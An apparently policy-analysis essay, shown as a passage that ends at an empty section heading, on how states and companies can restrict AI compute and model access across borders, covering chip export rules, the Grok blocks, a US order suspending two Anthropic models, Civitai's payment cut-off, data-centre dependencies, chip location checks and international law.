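The rule depends on honest answers from data centres, and some of them have strong reasons to lie or not to ask. A Chinese company can rent through a firm in a third country and conceal who owns it. Ownership can also change quickly. Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. These could reveal that a server had gone to China, but not that someone in China was logging in to one in Johor.

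It is also uncertain how hard Washington will try to enforce its controls. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said he might have delayed it to avoid "a blowup with China". Host governments can reasonably wonder whether Washington would ease enforcement again if it wanted something from Beijing.

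The rule had some effect before BIS punished anyone under it. By early December, shipments to Singapore were stalling while suppliers worked out what information they needed, according to *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a Business Times article by a trade specialist at the accounting firm PwC. Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries there, though the Singaporean government said those reports were unconfirmed. Banks can react similarly after a FATF grey-listing, turning away customers that no rule forbids them to serve. Such caution also delays lawful buyers, so it is little evidence of whether the rule will stop a determined evader.

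Companies can comment on the rule until mid-January 2027, and BIS may then change it. The first real evidence of enforcement should come after 17 February, when existing services for large Chinese customers will need a licence. BIS could approve many of the applications, and the rentals would then continue with Washington's permission.

### Using the same licences for AI safety

The rule is meant to deny computing power to China and other embargoed countries. Whether it applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing the customer gets. Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, it does not depend on how the customer uses that computing. A Japanese company could train a dangerous model in Johor without coming near the 12-million limit, while a Chinese hospital wanting the same number of chips for medical research would be subject to it.

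The United States could also use the same licences to enforce AI safety rules. BIS could approve chips for a Malaysian data centre on condition that the operator reported large training runs, had the resulting models evaluated or admitted inspectors. Operators already have to collect information on their customers for chip sellers, and Malaysia is drafting a law that will require them to disclose their chips. Both requirements could be extended to cover how the chips are used, although this would require technical staff that Malaysia may not have.

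Malaysia and Singapore were willing to help keep chips from China, but that does not show they would accept safety conditions. They were giving up one group of customers and could present this as protecting their reputation for honest trade. Safety conditions would affect all customers, including local companies, and would achieve little in Malaysia unless they also applied to the American operators that now need no country licence. But they might be easier to accept because they would not force the two governments to take sides between Washington and Beijing. The bigger obstacle is that the American government, which issues the licences, opposes international regulation of AI.

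## Model-hosting providers: what shuts off a model served from abroad

American licences can limit how many chips a Malaysian data centre gets for its Chinese customers, but running a finished AI model takes far fewer chips than training one. Governments and companies have therefore used other methods to shut off AI services run from another country. In January 2026 three South-East Asian states blocked the chatbot Grok within their borders. That June the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving foreigners. A year earlier, payment companies cut off a website that shares image models. These measures restricted access to services and could not have recalled models that people had already downloaded.

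### How little hardware hosting needs

The November 2026 rule's limit for serving Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, or 757 H100 chips. An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, needs 1 terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them (two standard servers) hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves some room for the conversations in progress. A data centre could therefore run 47 copies of this model for Chinese companies without reaching the limit.

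Suppose each copy produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, a modest assumption for a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The 47 copies together would then produce about 8 billion tokens a day, enough for 8 million answers of 1,000 tokens. That would be plenty for a large company or a small country, though the biggest chatbots need much more.

The limit is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but not to serving one. Working on 16-bit numbers, as is common in training, at 40 per cent efficiency, the same 757 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times as many. Training with eight-bit numbers could at best halve that gap.

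Holland & Knight explain that the limit also counts computing that a customer from elsewhere uses to provide models to a Chinese company. But two servers are far below the limit, whoever rents them. To stop a provider from serving a model, outsiders usually have to target something else it needs, such as its connection to users, its home government's permission or its income.

### Three countries block Grok

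Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. At least 23,000 images showed the sexual abuse of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

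X and xAI are American companies, so this time the United States was the host state and other governments wanted it to accept restrictions. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (Ng and Tarigan, Associated Press, 2026). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

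A government usually blocks a service by telling internet providers in its country not to connect users to it. The government needs no help from the host state to do this. However, many users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country, and the service keeps running for users in other countries.

All three governments said they would restore access once X and xAI complied with local law and improved their safeguards, according to the Lowy Institute. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that access was back after X agreed to safety measures. Indonesia seems to have taken a few days longer, as its ministry announced on 1 February that Grok could resume after X described its new measures in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk’s Grok to resume service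 after ban* (2026).

X first restricted Grok on 8 January, two days before Indonesia blocked it, by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. Critics said this did not fully solve the problem, according to The Nightly's *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok*. On 14 January X said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general opened another that day.

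The blocks were therefore only one of several pressures on the company, and they probably mattered less to it than the threat of action in California or Europe. But they got X to make promises to the three governments within about three weeks. The promises were not entirely reliable. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people after the new limits, when users said the subjects had not consented.

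### The American response to Britain and France

Britain considered going further than the South-East Asian governments by blocking X itself. Ofcom can ask a court for such an order, but its officials said in January that the evidence would have to meet a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). The United States objected before Ofcom had sought an order. Sarah Rogers, an under-secretary of state, said that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The State Department was considering travel bans on British officials (Washington Examiner, *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*).

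Britain did not ban X. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether the company had broken the law. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X has, it must send the company its provisional findings and let it respond before making a final decision.

The investigation has led to some changes without a ruling. X closed a gap that had let accounts without an age check see material labelled as pornography. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, stopped British users of the separate Grok service from viewing, making or sharing pornography. American threats may have made a ban less likely, but they did not stop Ofcom from getting these changes.

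Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April. They were investigating suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and making sexual deepfakes, among other offences. On 18 April Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US Justice Department had refused to help. The department's letter reportedly called the case an attempt to regulate free expression in a way contrary to the US constitution. The prosecutors said they knew of no such letter, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

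If the Journal's report is right, the American refusal would make the case much harder for the French. Their police can search an office in Paris, but they need American cooperation to get records and compel witnesses in the United States.

Free speech is a weak defence of the images, since American law also forbids sexual images of children. It is a better argument against blocking all of X, which would also silence people who had done nothing wrong. Still, Washington's position is hard to reconcile with its demands on others. In the same year that it resisted foreign rules for an American company, it told data centres in Johor and Singapore to collect customer information for American officials.

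### Fines and market bans in the European Union

The European Commission can fine large platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data. In July 2026 it accepted the measures X had proposed to correct these violations, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). European enforcement therefore led X to propose changes, despite American opposition.

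The Commission opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026, and it was still under way in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She thinks the Commission should enforce the law it already has, and doubts that a new law was the best answer. The EU's ban on AI tools for making nude images of people without their consent began to apply that week.

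X has offices and advertisers in Europe that it could lose, but a provider with no European assets can refuse to pay a fine. American courts generally do not collect fines for other governments. French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet, €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. Clearview had no establishment in the EU and argued that European privacy law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct.

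The EU's AI Act will run into the same difficulty. The maximum fine for a banned use of AI is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU for regulators to contact, but a provider that intends to ignore the fines can ignore this requirement too.

Keeping such a provider out of the market is more promising, because the companies that connect it to European users often have assets in Europe. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. This made the app harder to get, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's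 open-weight models and run them, or use them through another company.

### An American order shuts off two models

A provider's home government can do much more than a foreign regulator. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic, an American AI developer, an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

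The statement does not name the agency that sent the directive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* attributes it to the White House, although BIS would be the obvious candidate.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company disabled both models for everyone because it had no way, at short notice, to tell the foreign users targeted by the order from its American ones.

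Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account of the danger may be incomplete.

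In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in American use of export controls. The directive also went further than BIS's earlier advice, which had left remote use of chips outside the rules.

The American order was far more powerful than Indonesia's block, which could only keep Indonesia's own residents away from Grok. One letter from Washington removed two models from users worldwide, regardless of where the servers were. If some of the servers had been in Japan, for example, the Japanese government could hardly have kept the service running without the company.

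But the order worked because Anthropic is subject to American law and has not released its models' weights. If the weights had already been available for download, the order would have come too late to stop people from using copies. The episode also showed foreign customers that the US government could cut them off without warning, which gave them a reason to prefer open-weight models or models from other countries. Using this power too often would weaken it by driving more customers to those alternatives.

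### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is an American website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Many of the pictures are pornographic. In January 2025 its payment processors told it to remove all sexual content or lose their services, according to Civitai (2025).

Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment processors with smaller changes. In April it added new categories of content to its moderation system, and in May it banned models designed to imitate real people, which people had used to make fake pornography. It blamed both the processors and new laws in the United States and Europe for the ban, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Card payments ended anyway on 22 May, a day earlier than the processor had announced. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it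 could not undo the new restrictions, because other processors would not discuss taking it on without them.

Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards. By the company's own figures, the number of users buying its on-site currency fell 53 per cent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, though the ban on models of real people may also have driven some customers away. But the site survived, as AllOfMP3 did after Visa and MasterCard cut it off in 2006.

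In October Civitai opened a separate site without sexual content, Civitai Green, which takes cards through the payment company Stripe. The original site kept its adult content and continued without card payments. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai credits its improved moderation for the return of card payments. Keeping all adult content off the new site probably mattered at least as much, since the processors had demanded that.

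No court or regulator had ordered the cut-off, but it changed Civitai's rules within months. Processors also pressed Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, which restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A government could try to use the same companies against a model host abroad. This would work best against a host that depends on Western cards. A host in China can take payments through Alipay, and one that gives its models away may have no payments to block.

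### Copies that survive a takedown

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under its new policy, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Its users had already begun saving them, and the short notice Civitai gave uploaders also gave other users time to download them. More than 5,000 of the deleted models later appeared on Hugging Face, the American company that runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

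The uploaders gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" so that nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. They also built a separate website where a user could get a link to a copy by entering the model's old name, its old address, or its hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents).

Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies, because identical files have identical hashes. But changing one parameter slightly gives a file a new hash while the model works as before. A host can therefore remove exact copies easily, but it has to test what each model does to catch altered ones. Hugging Face removed some of the models that journalists reported to it but left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

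These were small add-ons to image models, but a model with a trillion parameters is much harder to share. At one byte per parameter, it would fill a terabyte, which is too much for most laptops but manageable for a company or a university. Running it would take the 16 chips in the example above. Deleting the original would probably stop casual users but have little effect on an organised group that had prepared for it.

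The European non-profit AI Forensics calls Hugging Face "the dominant open-source AI hosting platform", according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. If the purchase is completed, the main supplier of AI chips would also own the main site for downloading models, and both businesses would be subject to American orders.

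This concentration makes a takedown easier to arrange and increases its immediate effect, because many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically. But China has its own large platform, ModelScope, which Alibaba set up, and many Chinese developers publish their models on both sites. An American order to Hugging Face or a Chinese order to ModelScope would leave the copies on the other site in place. Removing a popular model from both would require both governments to agree, and would still not reach private copies.

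Some governments have tried to control models before they spread. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A related provision would have extended the control to some models made abroad with American technology. Neither covered open-weight models.

Since BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, an American developer can copy a closed model to a data centre in Brazil without that licence, though other restrictions, such as those on sanctioned customers, still apply. The June directive shows that the government can restrict access to a single model without a standing rule, but it applied to a service that Anthropic could switch off itself. If a developer loses control of a model's parameters, through theft or the seizure of a server abroad, it cannot switch the model off, and Washington would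 have to ask the host state for help.

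## What an AI data centre needs from other countries

A host state that runs open-weight models in its own data centre is safe from an order like Washington's June directive to Anthropic, but the data centre still depends on other countries. It needs software, chips, spare parts, money, electricity, network links and a company to run it. Losing some of these would stop work within minutes, while losing others would not matter for years.

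### The operating company

The company that runs a data centre holds the passwords, employs the engineers and decides who may rent the chips. Its headquarters are often in another country. Under the nationality principle in international law, a state can give its own companies orders about what they do abroad. It can enforce these orders by fining the company or prosecuting its managers at home. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid American warrant, wherever the data is stored. An operator ordered to cut off a customer could do so within hours by closing the account remotely.

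*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many data centres a home state could reach in this way. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool and checking the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with recorded investment of $360 billion. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

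American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the shares were 27 and 56 per cent. Weighting by investment raises the American share because a multibillion-dollar Microsoft campus then counts for far more than a ministry's server room. Projects operated by Chinese companies outside China accounted for 1 per cent of the total investment.

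The 48 per cent figure for the American share is rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment, so the American share of their sample could be from 48 to 84 per cent. Some planned projects will never open, and a dollar buys more computing in some countries than in others. The researchers also used the search tool to look for "sovereign" computing projects, so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centres. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce.

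Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is inside the United States. They concluded that the US government could claim authority over about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure mixes existing capacity with planned investment, but a later count of chips also found a large American share. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

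A host can resist by making it illegal to obey the foreign order. The European Union has had such a law since 1996, aimed at American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. But companies must then choose which law to break, and many European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

Going to court can help a customer regain suspended services. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled.

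The host's last resort is to seize the data centre. In 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of several Western companies, including the Finnish energy company Fortum and the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Local staff can keep a power station or a brewery running, but an AI data centre may depend on passwords and management software held abroad, and the operator could lock the machines before the seizure. The host would still have the chips, and its engineers could erase the machines and install new software. But other foreign operators would be wary of investing there, and the chipmakers would probably stop selling to the country.

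### Software and firmware

AI chips need drivers, programming tools and firmware (basic software stored in the hardware). Nvidia supplies these for most AI chips, and the US government could forbid it to provide updates. Installed copies would keep working, so a training run in progress would be unaffected. But over the following months and years, the operator would miss security fixes and support for new kinds of model.

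Software that regularly checks its licence with a company abroad can stop working much sooner. A host state that expects trouble can avoid such products, because the main tools for building and running models are open source and anyone can keep a copy.

China is building replacements for Nvidia's software as well as its chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

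### Chips and their substitutes

A ban on chip sales stops a data centre from growing after the last shipment, but installed chips keep working until they fail. The United States can impose such a ban through the licence rules it applies to Malaysia and Singapore. Taiwan could too, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the main suppliers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5 per cent of the total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. American companies therefore designed about 97 per cent of the computing power counted, though the comparison may leave out smaller Chinese suppliers. Richardson and colleagues also found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had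 chip information.

Huawei is the obvious alternative for a host that can't buy American chips. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. The year's target would equal about 380,000 H100s, an eighth of what Nvidia shipped in one quarter. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, must work without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and it gets far fewer usable chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

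Huawei exports few of these chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei supplied limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand. Epoch AI (2026) counts all of Huawei's AI chips as owned by Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

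Malaysia could become an exception. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government was considering an older Huawei chip for a $494 million national project but had not announced a supplier. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that the United States had warned against using those chips. A credible interest in Huawei still gives Malaysia bargaining power, even if it never buys the chips.

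Smuggling is another way to get chips, but estimates of its size range from millions of dollars to billions. The research group C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through South-East Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That would buy fewer than 500 H100s at around $30,000 each. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals of more than $100 million. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors have alleged a conspiracy involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. C4ADS counted only what it could document, while the larger figures come from politicians and prosecutors and may include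 deals that never delivered any chips.

### Location checks

A location check tells the seller or the government whether a chip is still where it should be. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within one millisecond, the signal can have travelled at most 100 kilometres each way, so the chip may be in Johor but can't be in Shanghai. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

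Nvidia already has location software, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that collects data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell chips and their successors, but not of chips from the H100's generation. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it.

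TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia has also not set a starting date. Basic location checks are ready to use, but it is unclear how well they would work against an operator determined to deceive Nvidia.

### Remote disabling

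Nvidia's monitoring software can't switch chips off. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left out this ability to answer fears of a hidden kill switch. Such fears are understandable, because a government that buys chips with an off switch gives whoever controls the switch power over its data centres.

In one proposed design, a chip would come with an allowance of operations and stop when it had used them up. It would restart only after receiving a new licence, signed with a key that only the issuer held. The host could not avoid this limit by disconnecting the data centre from the internet, because the chip would stop without a shutdown signal and the host would get no new licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each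 able to stop it. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

Nobody has built a working prototype of these counters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, then another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies had started when he published his paper in April 2026, the counters would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Chips sold before then would not have them, and a state with good laboratories might learn to remove them. Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so the realistic goal is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

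### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to make exporters protect advanced chips against diversion. The foreign affairs committee of the House of Representatives passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version let the department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, within a year of the bill becoming law. It did not require location tracking or remote shut-off. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects that predictable inspections give operators time to hide the evidence.

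The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement two weeks later supports his account.

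The MATCH Act is a US bill on the machines that make chips. American toolmakers may not service their equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service theirs, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls, and the Senate's version would allow an extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't match the controls in that time, the United States would impose its own rules on their companies.

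Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. ASML's finance chief argues that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but cutting off a buyer does encourage it to make its own machines.

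Neither the Chip Security Act nor the MATCH Act was law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach both to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The latest version of the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventories. The latest version of the MATCH Act would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version would have banned it from doing.

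Both bills mainly target China. The Chip Security Act would make it harder for other host states to pass on American chips unnoticed, and the MATCH Act could leave fewer Chinese chips for those states to buy.

### What a cut-off would do to 10,000 chips

Suppose a host has a cluster of 10,000 H100s, as powerful as the largest cluster anywhere, and then loses all access to new chips and spare parts. Real clusters are now much larger, but the proportions are the same at any size. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year, about 7,540 (10,000 × 0.91³) are left after three years. If the largest clusters elsewhere become five times as powerful each year, they are 125 times as powerful by then, and the host's cluster has only 0.6 per cent (0.754 ÷ 125) of their power.

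But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, each surviving chip achieves 27 times as much after three years. With 75.4% of its chips still working, the cluster can then do about 20 times what it could at the start (0.754 × 27). At the speed and efficiency assumed for the H100 in the first section, 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, the remaining chips could train an equally capable model in about two weeks.

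All three rates are uncertain. The failure rate roughly matches Meta's experience with Llama 3 in 2024, when faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. Over a year, that rate would equal about one interruption for every 11 chips, or 9 per cent. Not every interruption destroys a chip, so permanent losses may be lower, but a host without spare cables, fans and power supplies could lose more.

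Fivefold growth is a little high. Ansari says the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives 3.3-fold growth a year for all the world's AI chips, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, says the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The table shows the results at these rates and, in the last row, under much harsher assumptions.

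| Chips lost each year | Yearly growth elsewhere | Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips left after three years | Power compared with the largest clusters | Ability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5-fold | 3-fold | 7,540 | 0.6% | 20 times |
| 9% | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 7,540 | 1.2% | 17 times |
| 9% | 3.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 7,540 | 2.1% | 17 times |
| 20% | 5-fold | 1.5-fold | 5,120 | 0.4% | 1.7 times |

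The host falls far behind in every row, but it can always do more than at the start. With losses of 9 per cent, an efficiency gain of just 10 per cent a year would be enough to keep its ability from falling. This assumes the host can learn about and use the new methods, which may become harder if developers publish less or design them for newer chips. Open-weight models would help because others have already trained them.

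Smuggling would narrow the gap very little. The networks the senator's office described could easily supply the 900 chips a year needed to replace failures, which would cost about $27 million at $30,000 each. But keeping up with fivefold annual growth would take 40,000 more chips in the first year and 200,000 in the second.

Cutting off a host state's supply of chips limits its position relative to other states much more than it limits what its AI can do. That is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. It is less useful to a government that fears a particular AI ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the host may still reach that ability a few years later on its old machines.

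### Money, electricity and network links

Foreign lenders have the most influence before a data centre opens. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million, not counting the building, and a bank that pulls out can stop construction. Once the owner has paid for the chips, most remaining bills are for electricity and staff, which the host can usually pay in its own currency. Banks can still block payments from foreign customers, though state funds or other investors may replace the lost income. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 per cent of the projects they studied. Most were caused by political or regulatory problems in the host country or by a shortage of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

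An electricity cut takes effect immediately, but few outsiders can impose one on a country that generates its own power. Thailand could cut power to Myanmar's border towns because it supplied them. Singapore is vulnerable in a different way because it generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported gas.

Whether generators can replace the grid depends on the size of the data centre. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 14 megawatts, including cooling. To supply that, diesel generators would burn about 90,000 litres a day, which would fill three tanker lorries. The first stage of the campus in Abu Dhabi, at 1 gigawatt, would need more than 200 lorries a day. A small cluster could therefore keep running through a long power cut, but a large one would have to shut down once its fuel tanks were empty.

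Carriers can disconnect a data centre from the internet just as quickly, as McColo's carriers did in 2008. This would cut off customers abroad but have little effect on training, because the chips exchange data over cables inside the building. Staff can carry in the training data on disks, as the Chinese engineers did in Malaysia.

Slowing the internet connection would achieve almost nothing. Sending the 8 billion tokens a day in the previous section's example would take an average of about 3 megabits a second, less than many home connections carry. A 200-gigabyte model could leave the country over a 100-megabit-per-second satellite link in under five hours. Outsiders would have to block every route, and even then people inside the country could still use the service.

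### What different hosts lack

A small importer such as Kenya usually has land and electricity but lacks chips, software, large investors and companies able to run a big AI cluster. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Kenya, so it has some choice of partner. A foreign government could easily stop a large project in such a country before it opened, but would find it much harder to shut down a few servers running an open-weight model.

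An investor state such as the UAE has money, energy and its own operator, G42, but it lacks chips and the software that comes with them. It also relies on American companies to run some of its largest sites. If the US government cut the country off, local engineers would have to take over those sites.

China has its own money, electricity, operators and software. It also makes chips that are good enough for much of its work, though it does not have enough of them or the best machines for making more. Foreign governments could slow the growth of its data centres but have almost no way to turn them off. Their strongest leverage is in lithography, where China still depends on Dutch and Japanese companies to supply and maintain its most advanced machines.

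## What may lawfully be done to a state outside an AI agreement

Other governments can withhold much of what an AI data centre needs, but international law limits what they may do to a host state that has broken no obligation. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. If twenty governments agree to cap the size of training runs, a government that stays out breaks no treaty by allowing bigger ones. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the World Court said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, and a host state could make the same argument about its AI chips.

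### Duties that bind every state

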